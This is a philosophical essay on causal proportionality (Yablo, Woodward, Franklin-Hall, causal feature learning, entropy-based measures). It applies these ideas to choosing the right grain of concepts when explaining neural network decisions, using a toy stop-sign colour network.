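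Baumgartner's objection is much weaker for networks. Registering red is the same thing as having a signal above 0.5, so it is more like total cholesterol than like the mind as non-reductive physicalists conceive of it. The amended definition therefore applies on terms that Baumgartner accepts. On those terms, a concept inside the network has no causal powers beyond those of its realizers, but people who explain networks in concepts need only that the output depends on whether the signal is above 0.5, which it does.

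### Changing a concept means choosing activations

A researcher who removes a concept from a network has to choose new activations, and there is usually more than one way to do it. Cholesterol shows why the choice matters. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol prevents it, so different ways of raising total cholesterol to the same level have different results. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that total cholesterol is therefore a bad variable for studying heart disease.

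The same thing can happen with a probe. Suppose that a probe for the toy network averages the signal and the spare and reports red whenever the average is above 0.6. The averages for scarlet, crimson, cyan and green are 0.95, 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, so the probe is right about every colour. Now give the network scarlet and remove red, as the probe measures it, in two ways:

- Set the spare to 0. The average falls to 0.45 and the probe no longer reports red, but the output is still STOP.
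- Set the signal to 0.1. The average falls to 0.55 and the probe no longer reports red, but this time the output changes to GO.

A researcher who tried only the first would conclude that the network doesn't use red, and one who tried only the second would conclude that it does. These conclusions conflict because the probe's definition of the internal concept mixes a number that the head uses with one that it ignores. If we define registering red by the signal alone, every way of removing it gives GO, whether the new signal is 0.2, 0.1 or 0.49. Once we know whether the network registers red, no further detail about the activations affects the choice between STOP and GO, a condition Woodward calls conditional irrelevance.

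So it makes sense to remove a concept in several ways and compare the results before drawing a conclusion. Woodward's amendment allows an intervention to change the concept's realizer, because that is unavoidable, but not to change other activations that affect the output independently. If an edit meant to remove "red" from a real network also altered how the network represents the sign's shape, and the output changed, the edit would not show that red was the cause.

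## What makes a description of a cause neither too specific nor too general?

By Woodward's minimal standard, "red", "scarlet" and even "scarlet or cyan" all name causes of the toy network's output, but only "red" seems proportional to it. Yablo worked out exact conditions for proportionality, using the example of a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at a scarlet target because it is red. She would peck at any shade of red but not at other colours, so "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too general.

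### Required and enough

Yablo tests a candidate cause against less specific and more specific versions of itself. The test relies on screening off, which in symbols is

x screens off y from e when (x and not y) > e,

where ">" means that if the first had been the case, the second would have been too. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the debate, states the rest of his account as two conditions:

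- A cause is enough for its effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
- A cause is required for its effect if no less specific version screens it off.

A proportional cause meets both. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, applies the conditions to Sophie, and the toy network gives the same verdicts when it receives scarlet and outputs STOP:

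| Candidate | Required for STOP? | Enough for STOP? |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet | No. A red that isn't scarlet is crimson, which still gives STOP. | Yes. The toy network has nothing more specific. |
| red | Yes. A colour that isn't red is cyan or green, and both give GO. | Yes. Red without scarlet is crimson, which still gives STOP. |
| coloured | Yes. There is nothing less specific to compare it with. | No. A colour that isn't red gives GO. |

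### Is the more specific claim false?

Sources disagree about whether Yablo thinks a cause must meet these conditions. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he holds that "red caused the peck" is true and "scarlet caused the peck" is false. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* calls it a mistake to read him as making proportionality necessary for causation. It cites his 1992 paper *Mental Causation*, where he denies that proportionality is necessary and says only that the more proportional of two candidates is normally preferable.

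Yablo's wording supports reading his two conditions either as necessary for causation or as a preference among candidate causes. In his paper on superproportionality, he writes that "c causes e only if" c meets both conditions, which makes them necessary. But in the same passage he introduces the principle as something we want from causes "as far as possible", and concludes only that a headache is a better candidate than a brain state for the cause of a wince. His settled view was probably that the conditions express a preference, though he once stated them as a strict rule.

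The strict rule is hard to accept because it makes "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" false. Any lethal poison would have killed him, so his death did not require hemlock in particular. Touborg credits this objection to Bontly and adds a case that McDonnell raised. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Nearly everyone agrees that her throw, not his, broke the window. But the window would still have broken if someone other than Suzy had thrown a rock, so her throw wasn't required. The rule leaves "someone's throw" as the only cause, which doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy. An explanation of a network could go wrong in the same way. If a photograph contained both a red sign and the word "stop", "red or captioned" might be the more proportional cause, but it would hide which of the two the network had relied on.

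Touborg keeps the rule but makes it relative to a domain, meaning the set of candidate causes under consideration. Drinking hemlock is proportional to Socrates' death unless the domain includes "drinking a lethal poison". Touborg thinks listeners usually adjust the domain, without noticing, to make what they hear true. This would explain Maslen's observation about a platform that collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms. "It collapsed because the weight was 1,600 kilograms" sounds fine until someone offers "because the weight was over 1,000 kilograms" as an alternative.

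When an explanation uses concepts, the domain is the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "scarlet" but not "red", a researcher can't use it to show that "scarlet" is too specific. A concept may explain the decision better than every other concept in the vocabulary and still be too specific or too general. To check, the researcher should add concepts slightly broader and slightly narrower than that one, because unrelated concepts won't reveal the problem.

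Listeners also need to know the facts before they can adjust the domain. Someone who knew little about Socrates might take the remark about hemlock to mean that he could tolerate every other poison. People who read an explanation of a network usually don't yet know what the network does, so "scarlet" is likely to mislead them about crimson. It doesn't matter much whether we call such an explanation false or only misleading.

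A description can also include more than the effect needed without including anything irrelevant. Yablo's *Relevance without Minimality* gives the example of the US Senate, which needs 51 members present for certain business. If 52 turn up, any one of them could have stayed away, but it would be odd to say that none of them helped. By contrast, if someone dies after drinking hemlock in a toga, the toga is irrelevant to the death. Networks can resemble the Senate because they often add up many activations and compare the total with a threshold. If a researcher removed the activations one at a time and called each one irrelevant because the output stayed the same, they could end up calling all of them irrelevant.

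### One value of the cause for each value of the effect

In 2010, Woodward restated proportionality in terms of interventions. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, quotes his condition, known as (P). It requires a systematic pattern in which different states of the cause go with different states of the effect, and it sets an ideal for describing that pattern:

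- (a) The description gives accurate information, openly or by implication, about when each alternative state of the effect would occur.
- (b) It gives only that information, so the cause has no alternative states that make no difference to the effect.

Franklin-Hall sums this up as a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. "Red or not" matches STOP and GO. "Scarlet or not" fails clause (a) because it implies that crimson gives GO. The exact hue fails clause (b) because it has four values for two outputs, and changing scarlet to crimson doesn't change the output. The raw activations of a real network fail clause (b) to a much greater degree, since vast numbers of activation patterns lead to the same label.

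Woodward concluded that (P) favours "red" over "scarlet" as an explanation of the pigeon's peck. Franklin-Hall points out that this depends on which alternative to scarlet we choose. Interventionism requires a variable to have at least two values but leaves open which ones, so the variable could have the values "scarlet" and "cyan". Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pigeon from pecking, and each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, so (P) provides no basis for choosing between this variable and "red or not".

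The trick works for any event that depends on something. We describe what happened in as much detail as we like and pair it with an equally detailed alternative that would have changed the outcome. For an image classifier, "it was exactly this photograph rather than exactly that one" satisfies (P) whenever the two photographs get different labels.

Researchers can make this mistake through their choice of examples. Suppose someone tests a concept on the toy network using scarlet signs as examples and cyan signs as counterexamples. A probe separates them without error, and replacing scarlet with cyan changes the output every time. These results fit the hypothesis that the network responds to red, but they fit "scarlet" and "anything but cyan" equally well. More scarlet and cyan signs would rule out neither alternative, but testing crimson would rule out "scarlet", and testing green would rule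 out "anything but cyan".

Woodward reformulated the condition in *Explanatory Autonomy*, partly in reply to Franklin-Hall. The new version, (P*), applies to causal claims that meet the minimal standard. Other things being equal, we should prefer those that represent more of the ways the explanandum depends on its causes. A claim can fall short by omitting some of this dependence or by implying dependence that doesn't exist. "Scarlet rather than cyan" implies nothing false, but it doesn't cover crimson or green, so "red or not" is better.

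### One giant cause

Franklin-Hall had already considered a repair of this kind, which she calls exhaustivity. It requires the values of the cause to cover every way in which the effect, or its alternative, might come about. She argues that this goes much too far. A real pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current, so exhaustivity favors a variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". Similarly, if foxes have eaten most of the rabbits in an area, exhaustivity implies that the best explanation of the shortage would cite "more foxes or a flood or hunters or rabbit influenza or an earthquake", which no ecologist would accept.

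A variable whose values are "red target" and "no red target" also covers every case, but it wrongly implies that the pigeon won't peck when there is no red target. The pigeon will also peck if someone stimulates its cerebellum. The same problem arises for the toy network when researchers can intervene on it. The network outputs STOP if the sign is red, but also if a researcher overwrites the signal with 0.9 while the sign is green.

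Woodward argues that we should represent things separately if we can change them separately. Someone can tickle a pigeon with or without showing it a red target, so colour and tickling belong in different variables. A plain target can't be both scarlet and crimson at once, so these are alternative values of a single variable, and we may merge them. The full explanation then includes several variables and their values on this occasion, namely a red target and no food, tickling or stimulation. The rule also explains why it was a mistake for the probe to average the signal and the spare, since a researcher can overwrite either number without changing the other.

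Franklin-Hall foresaw this reply too and has two objections. The first is that once an explanation may use several variables, one of them could be "scarlet rather than cyan", with others covering the remaining cases. This seems answerable, because a plain target has only one colour at a time, and splitting its colour among several variables would treat alternatives as if they could occur together. The second is harder to answer. If explanations may contain many variables, the most detailed account of the mechanism will count as the best one, because it answers every question a simpler account does and also covers what would happen if part of the mechanism broke. For a network, that would mean explaining each decision by listing every weight and activation.

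Thomas Blanchard defends interventionism differently. He argues that explanations are meant to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, and that moderately abstract explanations do this best. In the pigeon example, any target that wasn't red would have prevented the peck, but "scarlet rather than cyan" identifies only one such replacement. The giant cause adds instructions not to feed, tickle or stimulate the pigeon, although nobody was doing any of those things. Blanchard's account fits what people often want from an explanation of a network's decision, which is to know what to change to get a different one.

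### Functions that rise and fall

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object with an example from arithmetic. They consider an effect that depends on a numerical cause through a non-monotonic function, one that rises over some values and falls over others. The values 3 and 22 give the same result. If the value was 3, "it was 3" seems too specific by the standard that rejected "scarlet", and the proportional cause would be "it was 3 or 22". But it seems perfectly reasonable to say that the result occurred because the value was 3.

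Woodward can accept this under (P*). An explanation that gives the whole function and adds that the value was 3 represents all the dependence. It shows what would have happened at every other value, including 22, so there is no need to merge 3 and 22.

Suppose we change the toy network's prediction head so that it outputs STOP when the signal is above 0.8 or below 0.15. Scarlet (0.9) and green (0.1) now give STOP, and crimson (0.7) and cyan (0.2) give GO. The coarsest concept that captures this pattern is "scarlet or green". It sounds as silly as "scarlet or cyan" did for the original network, but here it is correct. We could also give the exact hue, along with a list of which hues lead to which output. An odd concept may therefore reflect an odd network, and we can't reject a concept just because it combines things that people would keep apart.

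The same reasoning applies to the original network. Someone who knows the exact hue and which output goes with each hue knows everything about how STOP depends on colour. So (P*) permits the coarse concept "red or not" but doesn't require it. Woodward's earlier condition was stricter, because clause (b) ruled out the exact hue.

The verdicts of (P*) also depend on the explanandum. For the confidence score, only the exact hue represents all of the dependence.

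### When the remaining detail is irrelevant

If (P*) doesn't tell us to leave out the finer detail, we need another reason to think that we can do so without losing anything. Woodward's reason is conditional irrelevance. Let H be a higher-level variable, L a lower-level variable that fixes its value, and E the effect. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given H, if

E when we set L to l = E when we set L to l′

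for every pair of lower-level states l and l′ that realize the same value of H. In other words, once we have fixed H, changing L in any way that H allows makes no difference to the effect.

In the toy network, both reds give STOP and both other colours give GO, so the exact hue is conditionally irrelevant to the output given whether the colour is red. The hue still matters given only whether the colour is scarlet, because "not scarlet" covers both crimson, which gives STOP, and green, which gives GO. If we are explaining the confidence score instead of the choice between STOP and GO, the exact hue matters even given whether the colour is red.

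This condition is stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that a higher-level state can have more than one realizer. The same total cholesterol level, for example, can be realized by different mixes of low-density and high-density cholesterol, but the mix affects the risk of heart disease. "Scarlet or cyan" also has two realizers, and they lead to different outputs. So finding that many activation patterns count as registering a concept doesn't help much unless we also know whether the differences among those patterns affect the output. In real networks they usually will to some extent, so any practical test has to measure how much.

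Conditional irrelevance also partly answers Franklin-Hall's objection about mechanisms. A complete list of weights and activations explains more than "red" does, but the extra explanations are of other things, such as the exact score or what a damaged network would do. If the network is intact and the question is why it output STOP rather than GO, the list adds nothing to "red" as an explanation of how the output depends on colour.

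But conditional irrelevance doesn't rule out the giant cause. Once we know that the pigeon received at least one of red, food, tickling or stimulation, which one it was makes no further difference to the peck. Only the rule about separate variables excludes that cause, and the rule can't be right as it stands, because it would also exclude the temperature of a gas. Temperature depends on the motion of many molecules, and in principle someone could speed up any one of them without the others. Nobody thinks this makes temperature a bad variable. If we allow an exception because the individual motions are conditionally irrelevant, the giant cause qualifies for the same exception.

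Comparing the routes by which the merged causes act may help. Franklin-Hall notes that a red target affects the pigeon through the visual part of its brain, while food might act through its sense of smell. In the toy network, scarlet and crimson both act by raising the signal. When several inputs produce the same internal state, and that state produces the output, there is a reason to group them beyond their shared output. Researchers can observe every step in a network, unlike in a pigeon. Comparing routes wouldn't settle every case, though, because different routes often meet before the output.

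### Stability

Even a perfectly proportional explanation may hold only in unusual conditions. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, discuss a separate virtue called stability. A causal relationship is stable if it holds across a wide range of background circumstances, especially important ones. A background circumstance is anything that the statement of the cause and effect doesn't explicitly specify. For example, whether the pedal is connected to the motor is a background circumstance of "pressing the pedal makes the car accelerate."

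Blanchard and colleagues use an example that Woodward took from Kendler, in which a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true of someone who can afford to jump and lives near a suitable bridge. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds in those circumstances and many others, so it is more stable and explains more. They call this kind of stability breadth.

They distinguish it from guidance, which they illustrate with cholesterol. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" hold in the same circumstances, because only the low-density kind causes the disease. The second claim is better because it includes a condition the first omits.

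A small change to the toy network shows that a description can be proportional in one condition without being stable across conditions. Suppose that at dusk the signal for each red falls by 0.3. Scarlet drops to 0.6 and still gives STOP, but crimson drops to 0.4 and gives GO. "Red" is therefore proportional to STOP in daylight but too general at dusk, and an experimenter who worked only in daylight would not discover this. "The signal was above 0.5" is proportional to STOP in both conditions.

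The description closer to the output is therefore the more stable one. Blanchard and colleagues find the same pattern in medicine. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism by causing thrombosis, but smoking can cause thrombosis too, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" holds more broadly than "pregnancy causes embolisms". In a network, each step towards the output will tend to give a more stable explanation. At the last step, the explanation is that the network output STOP because a number exceeded its threshold. That explanation would hold under almost any conditions, but it gives no information about the sign.

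### A concept that renames the output

Franklin-Hall shows that a preference for stability doesn't rule out the giant cause either. Each route to a peck needs its own background conditions. The pigeon can't respond to a red target in the dark, for instance, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. A cause that combines all the routes depends on all of those conditions, so it is less stable than "red" alone, and a balance between coverage and stability might favour a cause between the two. But we can remove this dependence by building the conditions into the cause. We replace "red target" with "red target in good light with intact nerves", do the same for every other route, and combine the results. The cause is now present in exactly the circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. It satisfies (P), covers every case and is as stable as a law of physics.

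The concept "whatever makes the network output STOP" is present in an input exactly when the network outputs STOP. It is therefore necessary and sufficient for that output, and once we know whether it is present, no other detail of the input matters. But as an explanation it resembles the one Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

On the toy network's four colours, "red" and "whatever makes it say STOP" are the same function. Both have the value 1 for scarlet and crimson and 0 for cyan and green, so any score we calculate from those values is the same for both. The difference must lie in how we specify the function. We can tell whether a sign is red without running the network, so "it said STOP because the sign was red" could have turned out to be wrong, unlike "it said STOP because the sign had whatever makes it say STOP".

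One way to exclude the empty concept "whatever makes this network output STOP" is to require the cause and the effect to be distinct. Franklin-Hall calls two variables distinct if every combination of their values is logically and metaphysically possible. A sign's redness meets this requirement, since a different network might output GO for a red sign. The empty concept does not, because it is contradictory for a sign to have whatever makes this network output STOP while this network outputs GO.

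That excludes the label but not a list. Someone could run the network on a thousand photographs, write down the ones that gave STOP, and offer "it is one of these" as the concept. The list doesn't mention the output, and it fits all thousand photographs, but it would fail on some new inputs. If we showed the toy network maroon, "red" would predict STOP, while the list "scarlet or crimson" would predict GO. Only a list of every possible input would avoid this problem, and nobody could write one for a realistic network. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of even 28 by 28 pixels. But that obstacle is only practical, and (P*), conditional irrelevance and stability give no reason to consider a complete list a bad explanation.

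Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on which variables an explanation may use, and she mentions two possible sources for it. The first is metaphysics. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, hold that certain properties are more natural than others and that only natural ones belong in causal claims. She is wary of this approach because in practice we would have to identify the natural properties by seeing which ones scientists already use.

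A second consideration is human interests. John Campbell suggests preferring variables that we can currently control. We can change people's behaviour much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which would favour psychological explanations. For networks, Campbell's criterion gives almost the opposite result, because a researcher can overwrite a single activation at least as easily as repaint a sign. The criterion does count against "whatever makes it say STOP", since nobody can add that property to a sign without first finding out what it is. But it gives us no reason to prefer "red" to "a signal above 0.5".

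## How can the right grain be computed for a network?

Yablo's and Woodward's conditions judge a concept after somebody has proposed it. With a network we can also work in the other direction, because we can run it on any input we like. We start with the inputs, record what the network does with each, and put together the ones that have the same effect. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, made this idea precise. Their method, causal feature learning, puts two inputs i and j in the same group exactly when

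P(T | do(I = i)) = P(T | do(I = j)),

where I is the input, T is the behaviour we want to explain, and "do" again marks a value that somebody has set. If there are more than two possible outputs, the probabilities have to match for all of them. Each group is a causal class, and the cause of the behaviour is the variable that records which causal class an input belongs to.

For the toy network, the method takes three steps:

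1. Show the network each colour and record the probability of STOP. It is 1 for scarlet and crimson, and 0 for cyan and green.
2. Put colours with equal probabilities together, which gives {scarlet, crimson} and {cyan, green}.
3. Define a variable with one value for each group.

This variable is "red or not", and we found it without listing any candidate concepts. The same steps would group white cats with white dogs in the black-or-white animal classifier, even though "cat" predicts its output well.

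### Fewer experiments

A classifier's output depends only on its input, so running it on an image is already an intervention. Chalupka and colleagues also considered people, animals and neurons, whose behaviour can have causes outside the image. In their main example, a hidden factor puts a vertical bar in an image and separately makes some behaviour more likely. A second hidden factor adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but drawing a vertical bar on the image by hand doesn't affect the behaviour.

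Images can be sorted into observational classes, which group images that predict the behaviour equally well, or causal classes, which group images that produce it equally often. Finding the causal classes directly would take an experiment on every image. But by the Causal Coarsening Theorem, for almost all probability distributions, each causal class is made up of whole observational classes, so images that predict the behaviour equally well also produce it equally often. A researcher can therefore find the observational classes from ordinary data, experiment on one image from each, and apply the result to the rest of the class.

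"Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a line has zero area. An exception occurs only if the hidden factors exactly cancel a real difference between two images. Chalupka and colleagues construct some of these cases. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that the theorem matters only to someone who accepts this notion of volume as a guide to which distributions we are likely to meet. Evolution and training don't produce systems at random, so it seems wise to experiment on a few images per class rather than just one.

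The theorem is useful for networks when we look at only some of the activations, because the others can then act as hidden factors. When the toy network runs normally, it outputs STOP whenever the spare is 1 and never when it is 0, which gives two observational classes. If we set the spare ourselves and let the colours vary as usual, the network outputs STOP half the time for either value. These two experiments are enough to merge the observational classes into a single causal class.

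### What the image experiments found

Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on black-and-white images with bars and a little random noise. They trained a small neural network to predict an image's causal class, then used it to look for the smallest edit to each image that should reverse its effect on the behaviour. They checked whether each edit worked and added the result to the training data. Almost 40% of the edits failed at first, but after twenty rounds only about 6% did. By then the edits added or removed horizontal bars and left the vertical ones alone.

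Chalupka and colleagues also used handwritten digits, where the behaviour was online workers' answers to questions such as whether an image contained a 7. Over several rounds of training, the edits became more successful but larger, because changing what a person sees in a digit means changing whole strokes. The first network had found smaller changes that altered its own classification but not people's answers. They compare these to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool a network.

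These experiments show that the method can separate a cause from an equally good predictor, at least when the images are simple and the experimenters know the right answer. But the method learns another neural network that sorts images into unnamed groups. We can call the group {scarlet, crimson} "red" because we already had that word, but the experiments don't show that the method itself produces explanations in concepts.

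If we want to explain which class a classifier chose, the groups are the inputs that give STOP and the inputs that give GO, which brings back the empty concept "whatever makes the network output STOP". So the method computes which distinctions an adequate vocabulary has to capture, but somebody still has to find concepts that capture them and that we can recognise without running the network.

### Determinate effects

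Philosophers have since connected causal feature learning with Yablo's account of proportionality, and their version makes a proposed concept easier to test. Suppose we are told to make the sign red. The instruction is ambiguous because we could use scarlet or crimson, but the network will output STOP either way. An instruction to make the sign any color other than scarlet is also ambiguous, and in this case the output depends on which color we choose.

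A value of a concept has a determinate intervention effect if every way of bringing it about gives the same probabilities for the output. The best cause is the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects. Suppose a network outputs STOP for scarlet and crimson, and GO for cyan and green. There are fifteen ways to sort the four colours into groups, but only four keep the STOP colours separate from the GO colours. The coarsest of these is "red or not", which groups scarlet with crimson and cyan with green, because the other three split one or both of those pairs.

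The two parts of this definition correspond to Yablo's two conditions. A cause that is enough for its effect has a determinate effect, and choosing the coarsest such cause ensures that the effect requires it. But the new definition also works when causes only change probabilities, and can compare variables that cover different ranges of inputs. Variable A refines variable B if every value of A guarantees some value of B, and every value of B is guaranteed by at least one value of A. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore refines "red or not". Franklin-Hall's cyan case is no longer a tie, because the coarser variable also has determinate effects.

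The argument for preferring the coarser variable is that a bare causal claim about it is more informative. If "red or not" is a determinate cause of "STOP or GO", then so is every refinement of it. All realizers of a coarse value have the same effect, so a refined value within it, such as scarlet within red, has that effect too. Red and not-red have different effects, so some refined values must also differ in their effects. From the claim about red we can derive that the output depends on scarlet rather than cyan, scarlet rather than green, crimson rather than cyan, and crimson rather than green. We can't derive the claim about red from the claim about scarlet and cyan, because that claim leaves open what crimson and green do. Ordinary conditionals behave similarly. "If it's red, the car stops" entails "if it's red and shiny, the car stops", but not vice versa.

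I find this argument convincing for bare claims such as "X causes Y". But a complete list of which hue gives which output is at least as informative as the claim about red, since the list entails everything that the claim does. The argument also assumes that the listener knows which colours are red. Someone who had never heard of crimson would need to be told that it is a red before deriving anything about it. This matters little for colours, but it would matter a lot for a concept that the listener can recognise only from a few examples.

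### Measuring the fit in bits

A concept with almost determinate effects fails the definition just as completely as a useless one. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, use measures that come in degrees. The measures rely on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable's value, which for a variable Y is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

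The result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, as does the toy network's output, because STOP and GO are equally likely. Mutual causal information is the amount by which setting the cause X reduces uncertainty about the effect Y:

I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂),

where the hat shows that X takes its value by intervention. Gebharter and Eronen assume that the interventions produce each value as often as it normally occurs. They then divide the mutual causal information in two ways:

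- specificity = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y)
- proportionality = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂)

Specificity is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes. Proportionality divides the mutual causal information by the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about cause and effect together. The joint entropy is the sum of the mutual causal information, the uncertainty about the effect that remains given the cause, and the uncertainty about the cause that remains given the effect. A concept therefore scores lower for both missing detail and surplus detail, the two faults that Woodward's condition (P) rules out.

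The concept "scarlet or not" only partly determines the output. If the colour is scarlet, the output is certainly STOP. Three times out of four the colour isn't scarlet, and the chance of STOP is then one in three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the concept provides 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. The concept also includes surplus detail, because it separates scarlet from crimson although both give STOP. When the output is STOP, the two colours are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty half of the time, or 0.5 bits on average. Specificity is 0.311 / 1 = 0.31, and proportionality is 0.311 / (0.311 + 0.689 + 0.5) = 0.21.

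| Concept | Information about the output | Left open about the output | Surplus detail | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red or not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| exact hue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| scarlet or not | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| scarlet or cyan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows an advantage over Woodward's minimal standard, under which "scarlet or cyan" is a cause of the output. Here that concept scores zero, because with colors drawn at their usual frequencies, the output is STOP half the time whether the concept is set to present or absent.

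But the scores depend on how common each colour is in the inputs, as well as on the network. Suppose reds still make up half of the inputs, but nine in ten reds are now scarlet. The specificity of "scarlet or not" rises from 0.31 to 0.76, though the network is unchanged. By contrast, whether a concept has a determinate effect doesn't depend on these frequencies, provided that the set of possible colours stays the same. A high score on one collection of inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another, so researchers should report which inputs they used.

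### Does the higher level win?

Using their measures, Gebharter and Eronen find that higher-level causes are more proportional than their realizers in some cases but not in others. Their numerical examples fit the toy network well. For the choice between STOP and GO, "red or not" has a proportionality of 1 and the exact hue has 0.5. For the confidence score, which has a different value for each colour, the exact hue is more proportional. If we made the score partly random, so that both reds gave 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability and both other colours gave 0.2 or 0.1, "red or not" would again be more proportional, at 0.5 compared with 0.33.

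List and Menzies expect the higher-level cause to be the better one in most cases, because the choice of realizer usually makes no difference to the effect. When it makes none, the higher-level cause is always at least as proportional as the lower-level one. Gebharter and Eronen doubt that this condition holds very often. In a brain, one mental state might lead to another with a probability of 0.7 under one neural realizer and 0.69 under a second, and that small difference is enough to violate the condition. They also show that the higher-level cause can still be more proportional when the condition fails, so no general argument settles how often it is. For a neural network, researchers can test which level is more proportional.

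Gebharter and Eronen then turn to autonomy, the idea that higher-level causes have powers, or provide explanations, that their realizers do not. They claim that proportionality can't establish autonomy, although many philosophers have hoped it would. Their reason is that the amount of control a cause gives us over its effect depends on its specificity. The exact hue fixes whether the colour is red, so anyone who can set the hue has all the control over the output that setting redness could provide. A higher-level cause can therefore be as specific as its realizer but never more so. In one of their examples, the higher-level cause is more proportional than its realizer (0.085 against 0.069) but less specific (0.158 against 0.195).

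The same goes for explanation, if a good explanation lets us answer many questions about what would have happened had things been different. Gebharter and Eronen adopt this standard from Woodward and Hitchcock, and acknowledge that others might give different results. By this standard, no vocabulary of concepts can explain a network's output better than the complete input does, because the complete input fixes the value of every concept.

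Woodward makes the weaker claim that the higher-level explanation is no worse if the lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant. Gebharter and Eronen agree, and their measure supports it, since "red or not" and the exact hue both have a specificity of 1. They add that proportionality adds nothing to specificity here, because (P*), which has no clause against surplus detail, is itself a requirement of specificity.

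That seems right to me, and I think it is enough for people who explain networks in concepts. They only need to be allowed to leave out the hue, whether or not mentioning it would have been a mistake. They can then choose "red" for practical reasons, such as that it is shorter and easier to check. Gebharter and Eronen allow for such reasons and set them aside only because their question is about autonomy.

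### Scores and classes

Causal feature learning groups inputs together only if they give exactly equal probabilities, which rarely happens in real networks. A classifier might give one photograph of a stop sign a score of 0.9731 and another 0.9732. If we want to explain the score, the two photographs belong in different groups, as do the inputs in almost every other pair. The right vocabulary then has about as many concepts as there are inputs. Chalupka and colleagues restricted their first paper to behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, and didn't cover continuous outcomes. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* that exact grouping achieves nothing when every input has a different effect.

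One remedy is to make the effect coarser. Huang and colleagues divide a continuous outcome into intervals, or bins, and group inputs that have the same probability of landing in each bin. They prove that the Causal Coarsening Theorem still holds. But the choice of bins can determine the concepts. For the toy network's score, equal bins between 0 and 1 give these results:

| Number of bins | Groups of colours |
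|---|---|
| 2 | {scarlet, crimson}, {cyan, green} |
| 4 | {scarlet}, {crimson}, {cyan, green} |
| 10 | {scarlet}, {crimson}, {cyan}, {green} |

The other remedy is to keep the score and allow some tolerance. The two reds have an average score of 0.8, and each is within 0.1 of it. Cyan and green have an average of 0.15, and each is within 0.05 of it. So "red or not" passes with a tolerance of 0.1, while "scarlet or cyan" fails because its average is 0.55 and both scores are 0.35 away from it. Proportionality calculated from entropy for the score is 0.5 in both cases, because entropy ignores how far apart the scores are.

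Exact equality always sorts inputs into one definite set of groups, but equality within a tolerance can allow several. If any two members of a group may differ by at most 0.05, a score of 0.45 could be grouped with either 0.40 or 0.50, but not with both. In practice, researchers use a clustering algorithm to form the groups, and with k-means, a common one, they choose the number of groups beforehand. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate groupings always exist, in the sense that the average effect within any sizeable part of a group is close to the average for the whole group. This guarantee still allows a few members of a group to behave very differently from the rest.

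*QCC-WM* (2026) uses soft groupings instead of sharp ones to build higher-level variables for a model that predicts what images will look like after an action. It treats these variables as aids to prediction and warns that interventions inside the model don't guarantee that the variables match the real causal ones.

A classifier already divides its scores by class, so researchers don't have to invent a division. The toy network uses a threshold, and an ordinary classifier picks the label with the highest score. If we explain the chosen class instead of the exact score, photographs that score 0.9731 and 0.9732 fall into the same group, and exact grouping works for any number of inputs. The right grain for the toy network then changes from the exact hue to "red or not".

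Photographs with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 also fall into the same group, which is a serious omission for some purposes. In the dusk example, where crimson no longer gives STOP, explaining the daylight class would have given no warning, but explaining the score would have shown that crimson was closer to the threshold. The class is enough to explain why the car stopped, but someone who wants to know how easily it might have failed to stop needs an explanation of the score.

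### May a good explanation lose information?

In real networks, even the chosen class will rarely match concepts that people can name exactly. We then have to decide whether an explanation can be good if it leaves out something that affects the output.

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, written for a symposium on Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, Kinney and Lombrozo argued that people accept such losses all the time. We say that smoking causes lung cancer, when we could say that smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years does. Suppose Marlboro cigarettes were slightly more likely to cause cancer than other brands. Woodward's account would then favour a variable that distinguishes the brands, but a person who wants to avoid cancer may reasonably ignore the brand and conclude that they shouldn't smoke. This result is awkward for Woodward because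 he treats the way people actually reason as a guide to how they ought to reason.

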